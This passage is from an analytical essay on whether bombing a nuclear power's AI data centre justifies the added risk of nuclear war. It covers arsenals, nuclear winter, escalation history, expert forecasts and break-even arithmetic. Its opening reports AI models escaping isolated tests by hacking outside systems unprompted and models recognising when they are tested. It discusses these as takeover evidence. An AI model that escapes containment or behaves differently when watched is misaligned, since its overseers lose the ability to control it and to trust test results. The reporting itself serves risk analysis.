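Evidence about how AI systems behave bears more directly on the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Anthropic and Meta later admitted to hacks by their own systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as models escaping from internal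 testing. According to Marks, nobody had asked the models to do it. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

These incidents make it harder to believe that developers can reliably contain a system that tries to escape. They are much weaker evidence that such a system would try to seize power, or would succeed, because the models were being tested on their hacking skills when they hacked something they weren't supposed to. The aftermath gives some support to Kraus, who had objected that in Yudkowsky and Soares's story nobody suspects the AI until it is too late. In reality people noticed, the companies published what had happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow development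 deliberately, but by the end of August OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model.

The expert panel's latest figures don't reflect any of this, because that survey closed on 10 June. The next survey may show whether the escapes changed anyone's mind. The tournament results give some reason to doubt that they did, since the most and least worried participants largely agreed about what would happen in the short run. If both groups expected events like the escapes, seeing them happen will not settle their disagreement.

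AI developers still rate the present danger as low. Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 found a low risk that its AI would carry out research on its own with catastrophic results, though the company was less confident of this than before and reported "early signs of potential acceleration". Anthropic has an interest in calling its own product safe, but Hubinger, who has said publicly that AI might kill everyone, agreed with the low rating. For a run that would produce models like those of 2026, p is probably well below 1%. The double-digit figures become relevant when a run could plausibly produce AI that takes over AI research, and developers' reports suggest that this point is getting closer.

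## How destructive a nuclear war would be

The break-even formula has so far used 2 billion, or a few other round numbers, for the deaths in a nuclear war (L_N). The real figure could be a hundred times lower than 2 billion or three times higher. It depends mostly on who owns the data centre and how much soot would rise from burning cities.

### Arsenals and immediate deaths

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had a total of 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) puts the usable stockpiles at 4,400 for Russia, 3,700 for the United States, 620 for China and about 60 for North Korea. Most of these governments publish almost nothing about their warheads, so the smaller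 totals are especially uncertain. North Korea may have enough fissile material for 90 warheads.

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 150,000 and 246,000 people, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Many cities are now much larger. In 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published estimates for several possible wars. In one, India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs over cities, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT), and 27 million people die immediately. In another, they use 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, and 127 million die. That is about 270,000 deaths per 15-kiloton bomb and half a million per 100-kiloton bomb.

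At those rates, North Korea's 60 warheads would kill between 16 million and 30 million people if every one hit a crowded city. The warheads could be either size, since two of North Korea's nuclear tests had yields of 10 to 20 kilotons and one exceeded 150. Some missiles would fail and others would be aimed at military bases, which would lower the toll, but American nuclear retaliation would add deaths in North Korea. The earlier figure of 20 million deaths for a war with North Korea is therefore reasonable, though a war that ended after two or three warheads might kill only a million.

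Most studies of nuclear casualties focus on India and Pakistan or on the United States and Russia, so deaths in a war between the United States and China have to be estimated from other scenarios. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes a "moderate-scale" exchange of 400 warheads. If 200 of them hit cities and each killed half a million people, 100 million people would die immediately.

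Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would immediately kill 360 million people. They assume that 4,400 warheads would hit cities in seven countries, including China and Japan. That is more warheads than the nine nuclear powers together now keep on missiles and at bomber bases, and more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. The National Academies assume that each country would hold back half its stockpile in case it had to fight another country. If only half of 2,000 warheads hit cities, the immediate toll might be closer to 200 million.

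### From burning cities to famine

Most of the deaths in the highest estimates come later, from nuclear winter. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more by breaking gas pipes and buildings. If enough material burns at once and the wind is light, the fires merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm, as did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

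The smoke carries soot, and below about 12 kilometres rain washes most of it out within weeks. Soot that gets higher can reach the stratosphere, where there is no rain. Because it is black, it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Winds then spread it around the world, and it can stay up for years. Smoke from Canadian forest fires did the same thing on a small scale in 2017.

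With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land cools within weeks and rainfall declines. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the average global temperature fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than now. The magazine Eos reported that, in the same simulation, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rainfall by 58%.

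Xia and colleagues fed results like these into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's main crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the next five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they yielded about 90% fewer in the third and fourth years. The table shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is the one between the United States, Russia and their allies.

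| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Immediate deaths | People left without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

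These figures assume that countries stop trading food altogether, which is pessimistic. They also assume, optimistically, that each country divides its food to keep as many people alive as possible and feeds people half of the grain that now goes to animals. The calculation leaves out the loss of fertiliser, fuel and electricity, which would make harvests worse. It also uses the population of 2010. If the same share of today's 8 billion people starved, the 5.3 billion in the last row would be 6.4 billion.

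The death toll depends heavily on the assumption about trade. Xia and colleagues found that if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally worldwide, everyone would have enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In their model, then, the 2.5 billion deaths in that row would come from a failure to share food, not from too little food overall. Equal sharing is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but even unequal sharing could save a great many people.

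### The dispute over soot

All of this depends on the soot reaching the stratosphere, and some scientists think that little of it would. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of a war in which each country drops 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. In one, Michael Mills, Alan Robock and two colleagues concluded in 2014 that the war would bring the coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years. They estimated from population density how much would burn and, without simulating the fires, started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already 9 to 13 kilometres up.

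Reisner and colleagues (2018), a team at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, did simulate the fires in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed most of it. Temperatures changed only slightly, for at most five years. When the team instead started with the soot at the height that Mills and colleagues had assumed, it found similar cooling to theirs. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot in the stratosphere would do, but disagree about how much would get there.

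Robock and two colleagues replied in 2019 that Los Alamos had modelled the wrong fire. It had used data from an Atlanta suburb with less than a tenth as much fuel as any of the Indian and Pakistani cities in the earlier studies. That was too little to start a firestorm, which needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The simulated air was also too dry for clouds to form in the smoke and lift it higher. And the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

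In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of clouds needed more research. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. When they ran the simulation again with more fuel, the fire ran short of oxygen, so raising the fuel from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams only multiplied it by six. They also said that by assuming all the burnt fuel became soot, they had probably overestimated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100.

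A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that either side could be right, depending on the fuel. In its simulations, when 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, rain removed the soot and the climate did not change. When 16 grams burned in 100 simultaneous fires like the firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the Earth cooled for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Hamburg had 12 to 47 grams of fuel per square centimetre in 1943, but much of it was wood. There are no good measurements of how much of a modern city would burn.

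Robock's objection about Atlanta and the Los Alamos point about concrete are both convincing, but neither settles what would happen in a much larger war. The 2018 study covered 100 small bombs, and its lead author, Jon Reisner, has estimated that an attack on 50 to 100 cities in one region could significantly affect the climate. A full exchange between the United States and Russia could easily hit more cities than that. However, Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago still produced no firestorm.

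The National Academies' 2025 review found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about urban fires, the smoke they give off and how societies would react. The committee did not side with either group, ran no models of its own and attached no death toll to any scenario. It called for different teams to simulate the same wars with different models, which nobody had yet done. Florian Jehn makes the same recommendation in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Existential Crunch, February 2026). Jehn notes that many of the alarming papers reuse the same few climate simulations, and that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code.

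Jehn wrote the piece for a panel of 21 scientists that the United Nations set up to study the effects of nuclear war. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027. The last UN study of this kind appeared in 1988.

Hess recommends that governments assume the worst until scientists settle the matter. This is sensible advice about nuclear weapons in general, but it doesn't help much when avoiding the risk of war means accepting a different danger. A government that assumes the worst about nuclear winter will refuse to strike, even though assuming the worst about AI would lead it to strike. To compare the two dangers fairly, it has to average over the possible outcomes of each. If it 
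thinks a US–Russia war is equally likely to kill 200 million people or 6.4 billion, L_N is 3.3 billion.

### Survivors and recovery

Even in the worst of Xia and colleagues' scenarios, about a fifth of humanity would still have food. Australia would do best, because its wheat harvest would shrink little or even grow. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. But both countries might face many refugees, and islands that depend on imported fuel and medicines would struggle without trade. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

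In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. His estimate covers extinction and also a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.08%.

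These figures include the chance that no nuclear war happens, so they are too low for a government that wants to know what would follow if one did. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at about 4%. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by this one suggests, very roughly, that one in 50 such catastrophes would end in extinction. If a US–Russia war had a 1-in-50 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and otherwise killed 3.3 billion on average, L_N would rise to about 3.4 billion. The possibility of extinction therefore hardly changes the calculation for anyone who counts only people now alive.

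How many people survive the famine would depend on what people did in the first months. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, have looked at foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, which grows fast in cold, dim water, and protein from microbes in industrial tanks. Farmers could also move hardy crops towards the equator and build simple greenhouses. Existential Crunch cites a 2024 study that found such measures, with continued trade and food aid, might prevent most or even all famine deaths.

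That claim is about what is physically possible. The world stores only about nine months of food, so factories and seaweed farms would have to expand very quickly in countries that might have lost their power grids and ports. Governments would also have to keep exporting food while their own people feared starvation, and several restricted rice exports during the much milder crisis of 2007–2008. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets from these foods for a winter with 150 million tonnes of soot, lists damage to trade and industry among its main uncertainties. ALLFED's researchers helped Jehn with his summary, and a group that promotes emergency foods may be inclined to expect a lot from them. But Xia and colleagues' estimates of famine deaths, which allow for few of these measures, are probably too high if any large part of the world economy keeps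 working.

Survivors of the famine could still fail to rebuild. Losing fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, and some of that loss would add to the damage from the cold. A 2026 study that Jehn describes found that frost would reach deep enough to disrupt drinking water supplies across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Most climate simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, so nobody knows how long the damage would last. Countries that weren't bombed would keep their factories, universities and engineers, which makes a permanent collapse less likely than a long and miserable recovery.

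ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. AI could be one of them. If 4.7 billion people survived a US–Russia war, and the war raised the chance that AI would later kill them by five percentage points, this would add 235 million expected deaths to L_N. A war that began over a data centre might instead lower that chance by leaving the survivors determined never to build such a system, or raise it by convincing them that the people who had tried to ban it were the real danger.

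### How the adversary changes the break-even risk

The table gives a rough range of deaths for a war with each country, and the break-even war risk calculated from it. The low figures are for a war in which little soot reaches the stratosphere and many warheads miss cities or never leave their bases. The high figures are for a war followed by nuclear winter and no trade, with Xia and colleagues' famine estimates scaled to 8 billion people. The third column gives the break-even risk for the first illustrative case, where a strike prevents 160 million expected deaths from AI (a 10% danger, cut by a fifth). The last column gives it for a strike that prevents 8 million expected deaths (a 1% danger, cut by a tenth).

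| Adversary | Deaths in the war | Break-even war risk, 10% danger | Break-even war risk, 1% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 million to 200 million | 80% to more than 100% | 4% to more than 100% |
| China | 100 million to 3 billion | 5% to more than 100% | 0.3% to 8% |
| Russia | 200 million to 6.4 billion | 2.5% to 80% | 0.1% to 4% |

If a nuclear war would kill 20 million people in the case of North Korea and 3.3 billion, the average, in the case of Russia, the break-even risk for striking the same data centre is 165 times lower in Russia. If the danger from AI is 10%, a strike on Russia is worth making only if the added war risk is below about 5%. If the danger is 1%, the limits are 40% for North Korea and about 0.24% for Russia.

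The figure for North Korea assumes that the war involves no other country's weapons. If there is a one-in-20 chance that China joins in, and the war then kills 1.55 billion people, the midpoint of its range, the average toll rises from 20 million to about 97 million. The break-even risk for the 1% danger falls from 40% to 8%. Most of the expected deaths from attacking North Korea would then come from the unlikely case in which China joins the war.

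## How likely a conventional strike is to lead to nuclear war

No government has bombed a nuclear power's data centre to stop a training run, so there is no direct evidence for q, the amount by which such a strike would raise the probability of nuclear war. Estimates have to start from the ways a conventional attack could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

### From a destroyed building to a nuclear weapon

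A leader whose data centre has been destroyed could respond with a nuclear attack. For most countries this makes little sense, because the country that struck the data centre could retaliate with nuclear weapons and do far more damage than the original strike. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, Bunn (2026) agrees that deterrence makes it hard to imagine a leader rationally deciding to start a nuclear war. But he adds that leaders might use a few nuclear weapons if they thought this would avert a devastating defeat and frighten the other side out of responding.

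A state is most tempted to respond with nuclear weapons when it has no other effective way to hit back. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces permits nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on its leaders or on important strategic sites, which might well include a data centre if the government had staked its future on it. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

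The target may also misread the attack. To reach a site far inland, bombers have to get past air defences, and the attacker may destroy radars on the way. Some of the aircraft and missiles may be types that can also carry nuclear warheads. In the first minutes, a raid on one building could look just like the start of an attempt to destroy the country's nuclear forces, and leaders who expect to lose their missiles have a reason to fire them first. Russia can wait because it keeps many of its warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. North Korea has fewer weapons and worse radar, so its leaders might feel they had only minutes. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of AI could shorten that time further. A state that believes its rival's AI can find hidden missiles may be quick to launch in a crisis, even if the belief is wrong.

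Nuclear forces depend on radars, satellites and communication lines, many of which also serve conventional forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that helps detect incoming nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but such damage makes it harder for a government to tell whether a nuclear attack is coming. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply could accidentally have the same effect if it also blacked out a command post. North Korea's law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could launch its missiles after its leaders were dead, and Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

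Finally, the two sides could reach nuclear war through a series of reprisals, each of which seems proportionate to the side that orders it. China might answer the loss of a data centre by destroying one in Virginia and an air base on Guam. The United States might then attack the launchers that fired the missiles, some of which may also carry nuclear missiles. Suppose nuclear use is five steps away. If each step has a 50% chance of leading to the next, the chance of reaching nuclear use is about 3%. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 17%. A modest error in estimating how the other side will react to each strike therefore produces a large error in q.

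### A threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained around 1960 how governments can exploit this danger. Hardly anyone believes a leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But a leader can credibly take a step that neither side fully controls and that makes war slightly more likely, such as putting missiles on alert. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He compared the two sides to climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither will jump, but either can frighten the other by stepping onto loose ground. According to Bunn, President Kennedy asked during the Berlin crisis of 1961 for an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war".

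A strike on a data centre would work partly in this way. Besides destroying the chips, it would show that the attackers are willing to take risks and might take more. The target country could respond in the same way by sending its mobile missiles out of their bases and waiting for the attackers to back down. Both sides would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so their threats would be a poor guide to q. The danger would still be real, because the missiles would be out of their bases.

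An attacker may hope to stay below the level at which the other side would use nuclear weapons. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) suggests that Chinese leaders might reason this way about a limited attack on American AI sites, perhaps even one with a small nuclear weapon. American planners could reason the same way about a raid on China. But the country under attack decides where that level is, and it may have to decide within an hour.

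### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

States without nuclear weapons have attacked states that have them, and nuclear powers have attacked each other. The table lists seven of the main conflicts.

| Attack | What the attacker hit | Reply | How far nuclear threats went |
|---|---|---|---|
| China on the Soviet Union, 1969 | Border guards on a disputed river island | Artillery and rockets, then more border fighting | Soviet officials hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites |
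| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights | Full conventional counter-attack | Israel's defence minister reportedly proposed preparing nuclear weapons, and the prime minister refused |
| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of Kashmir | Ground and air attacks on India's own side of the line | Veiled threats from Pakistani officials |
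| India on Pakistan, 2019 | An alleged militant camp near Balakot | An air raid the next day and the downing of an Indian jet | Pakistan called a meeting of its nuclear command body |
| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | Alleged militant sites, then air bases | Drones and missiles against Indian bases | Reports of another such meeting, which Pakistan's defence minister denied |
| Ukraine on Russia, since 2022 | Refineries, Moscow, part of the Kursk region, nuclear-capable bombers | Missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities | Repeated threats and looser published conditions for nuclear use |
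| Iran on Israel, 2024 and 2025 | Air bases and cities | Air strikes on Iran | No open threat from Israel's leaders |

None of these strikes led to nuclear use. The Ukrainian raid of 1 June 2025 stands out because it damaged part of a nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian agents smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was about 20. Russia responded with more of the conventional bombardment already under way. Russia lost several nuclear bombers without using a nuclear weapon, so a government could presumably lose a data centre without using one.

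The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is less reassuring. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. Within four days India went from bombing alleged militant sites to bombing air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. American officials, who had at first kept their distance, pressed for a ceasefire, and the two sides accepted one on 10 May. If the United States had been one of the countries fighting, someone else would have had to press for the ceasefire.

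The record is weak evidence for a low q, partly because it covers only seven conflicts. If each had a 10% chance of going nuclear, there would still be about a 48% chance that none of them did. If each had a one-in-three chance, that would fall to about 6%. The record therefore makes it unlikely that attacks like these are extremely dangerous, but we can't use it to tell a risk of 1% from one of 10%.

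The attackers also limited their aims and targets. Egypt and Syria fought mainly to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967, and Egypt's army did not try to reach Tel Aviv. In 1999 India's government forbade its pilots to cross the line that divides Kashmir, although this made their task harder. In 2019 and 2025 India first struck sites that it linked to militants, not Pakistani army positions. These limits are probably one reason no one used a nuclear weapon. Several of the attackers also had no nuclear weapons, so they could not threaten to disarm their opponent.

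A single raid on a data centre could have a similarly narrow aim. But if the target country's leaders believed that the AI inside was about to make them supreme, or to save them from a rival's AI, losing it would matter much more to them than losing an empty militant camp or a river island. No country with a large nuclear arsenal has ever bombed the Russian, Chinese or American heartland. The attacks in the table are therefore better evidence about a strike on a regional power than about the strike that analysts in Washington have discussed.

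### Kennedy's choice in 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites. According to Time's account of the debate, Kennedy asked how the Soviets would react to an attack on Cuba. General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force, assured him that they would not respond if the United States made clear that it would fight if they did. He also predicted that the alternative, a naval blockade, would lead straight to war.

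Kennedy chose the blockade, and it did not lead to war. LeMay's other prediction was never tested, but he had made it without knowing that the Soviets had roughly 100 short-range nuclear weapons on the island. American intelligence had also badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops there. An invasion, which the chiefs expected to follow the air strikes, would have faced those weapons and troops. This is an important warning for such decisions, because an experienced officer advised bombing, confident of how the Soviets would react, without knowing what weapons they had.

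Kennedy's famous estimate of the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis is less reliable than it looks. Bunn gives it as one in three, and AI Frontiers gives it as between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds, with 100 million dead, to historians looking back. The estimate became public through Kennedy's aide Ted Sorensen, who was recalling the president's impression, not a calculation. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy was talking about the Soviets going to war, which might not have meant nuclear war.

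If Kennedy did believe it, he accepted an enormous risk for a limited gain. A one-in-three chance of 100 million deaths is 33 million expected deaths. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the missiles in Cuba made little difference to the military balance. Kennedy still thought he could not leave them there, because he had publicly warned the Soviets against installing them and expected giving in to invite a worse challenge over Berlin. Supporters of bombing data centres can fairly ask why a government that took such a risk to remove missiles should refuse a smaller one to try to prevent human extinction.

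But Kennedy also did a lot to reduce the danger. He chose a blockade, which killed nobody and gave the Soviets time to think. When a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, he did not order the retaliation his advisers had planned. He also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A government following his example would look for the AI equivalent of a blockade and be ready to offer something in return for an end to the training.

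### The decision not to bomb China

Soon afterwards the United States considered a preventive attack that resembles the AI case more closely. China was about to build its first atomic bomb, and Kennedy feared what Mao Zedong would do with it. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, perhaps by force, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

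In 1964 Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's planning staff, studied for Lyndon Johnson's administration whether to attack China's nuclear sites. He concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify a high military risk. He also found that an attack would only delay China's program, since China could rebuild, and that American intelligence might not know where all the sites were. In September the president and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, but left open attacking if war broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

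China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so it could not have retaliated with them. The risk was a long war in Asia and whatever the Soviet Union, still formally China's ally, might do. The president refused even this lower risk because the benefit looked small and temporary, whereas Kennedy had accepted a much higher one in Cuba because he found the alternative intolerable. Both decisions depended more on how bad the alternative looked than on any careful estimate of the nuclear danger. Leaders who are terrified of an AI may likewise order a strike without carefully estimating q.

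### Forecasts and war games

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Participants also estimated how much that risk would change if particular conflicts broke out before 2030. The table multiplies each group's median forecast by its median estimate of that change.

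| Conflict with 500 military deaths | Experts: risk rises from 5% to | Superforecasters: risk rises from 1% to |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| United States and China | 9% | 2% |
| United States and North Korea | 8.5% | 2% |
| India and Pakistan | 7% | 1% (no change) |

By this rough method, a conflict with China adds 1 to 4 percentage points to the risk, and a conflict with Russia adds 2 to 10. Individual answers varied widely, with about a quarter of the experts expecting a conflict between the United States and China to multiply the risk by five or more and another quarter expecting no increase. Only 11 superforecasters answered the question about China.

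These are the best published figures to start from, but they do not measure q. A raid that kills 50 engineers on a government's own soil may provoke it more than a war that kills 500 soldiers at sea. But those 500 deaths could begin a long war, while the raid might be over in a night. Williams and colleagues also caution that the answers do not show cause and effect. Someone told that the United States and Russia will fight may raise their forecast partly because the news implies that relations were already terrible.

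The survey also separates the first nuclear explosion from a very large war. The median expert thought that a deliberate nuclear explosion before 2030, other than a test, would quadruple the risk of a catastrophe to 20%. The median superforecaster's answer implies about 7%. Most participants therefore thought that a nuclear war could stop before it killed 10 million people. A government that uses the chance of any nuclear explosion for q, and the deaths in an all-out war for L_N, will greatly exaggerate the danger of a strike.

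Forecasts about the war in Ukraine show how much the wording of the question matters. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counter-offensive threatened Crimea. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from the same year, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%. Both estimates could have been right, because the first was for any nuclear use under a condition that never came about, while the second was for full-scale nuclear war under all conditions. The forecasters thought escalation was most likely to come from an accident or a false alarm, which is a reason not to base an estimate of q only on whether the target's leaders are rational.

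In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack took place, which was the more likely outcome under that estimate.

More specific forecasts would help. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), experts and skilled forecasters met in three workshops and estimated the chance of escalation in detailed hypothetical crises that policymakers might face. One purpose was to find out why people disagreed. A similar workshop that specified the weapons, warnings and damage in a raid on a Chinese data centre would be more useful than any figure adapted from a survey about naval clashes.

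War games can show what kind of pressure leads to nuclear use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and a wargaming group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology played out a war over Taiwan 15 times with nuclear weapons available, and players used them in some of the games. The share of games that went nuclear is not an estimate of the real risk, because the designers wanted to study nuclear decisions and chose a war in which such decisions would come up. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat seemed to threaten the Communist Party's rule, and offering China a way out did more to prevent nuclear use than threats did. Losing one data centre would not endanger the party, but a government that thought the loss meant permanent subjection to a foreign superintelligence could feel the same desperation.

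### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning to intercept the ship. They dropped the operation when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

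Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction. This greatly overstates the risk, because the Americans never boarded the ship, and even if they had, it would have taken many more decisions to get from a fight at sea to a nuclear exchange. The account also rests on four anonymous sources.

The episode does show how easily a false report can set forces moving during a war. Officials had time to check this one because the ship was not attacking anyone. After a raid on a data centre, Chinese officers might have to judge within minutes whether a second wave was coming, with similar software summarising the evidence. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI could speed up an escalating crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information. The mistake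 over the ship makes this more plausible, but it also shows that people can still catch an error if they have time. An attacker can give the other side some of that time by keeping the raid brief and immediately explaining its purpose. Experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter.

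### The risk of war if nobody strikes

A strike can also remove some of the existing risk of war. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that very rapid progress in AI would make nuclear war more likely, partly because the leading state cannot credibly promise its rivals that it won't dominate them. If a strike adds a 6% risk of war but stops a project that would have caused a 2% risk, q is 4%.

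The same problem of trust can raise q. Once a government has bombed a rival's data centre, it can't easily prove that it won't bomb the factories and power stations next, so the rival may fight because it expects worse later. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive, and a strike that delays a project by a year or two might have that effect.

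### A range for q

The most favourable realistic case is a single, brief raid on one isolated site, after clear warnings, by governments that have stopped their own training. For such a raid on a large nuclear power such as China or Russia, a defensible range for the added risk of a major nuclear war is about 1% to 10%. The bottom of the range is close to what the superforecasters' answers imply, and the top to what the experts' answers imply for Russia. China probably belongs in the lower half, because the survey's figures for it are lower and it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. That promise should not count for much, though, since most participants thought a similar American promise would not change the risk.

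For a strike on a small nuclear power such as North Korea, about 3% to 20% is a defensible estimate of the chance that it responds with nuclear weapons, even on a small scale. The survey's answers imply an added risk of 1 to 3.5 percentage points for a war that kills more than 10 million people, and an exchange of a few warheads must be more likely than that. North Korea has more reason than Russia or China to fear that any raid is the start of an attempt to remove its government, and it has fewer ways to respond without nuclear weapons. Even at the 20% estimate, there is an 80% chance that North Korea would not use them, as Yudkowsky expects.

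A campaign would be more dangerous than a raid. If the attackers had to destroy air defences, return for several nights or hit a dozen sites, an estimate above 20% for the risk of nuclear war would be reasonable, even for a large power. A higher estimate would also be reasonable if the attacker was racing to build the same AI.

If a strike on Russia would prevent 160 million expected deaths from AI, the break-even risk of nuclear war is about 5%. This is in the middle of the range for q, so better knowledge of q could change the decision. If the strike would prevent only 8 million expected deaths, the break-even risk is about 0.24%, which is below the whole range, so the strike isn't justified. For North Korea, preventing 160 million expected deaths justifies a strike anywhere in the range. If the strike would prevent only 8 million and there is a one-in-20 chance that China joins the war,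 the break-even risk is 8%, and q could be higher or lower than that.

These estimates rest mostly on judgement. History gives us a reason to doubt very high figures for limited attacks, but little else. The survey's numbers are opinions about other events, and applying them to a strike on a data centre requires a further guess. A careful analyst could halve the bottom of either range or double the top without contradicting the evidence.

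## How much AI risk a strike would remove

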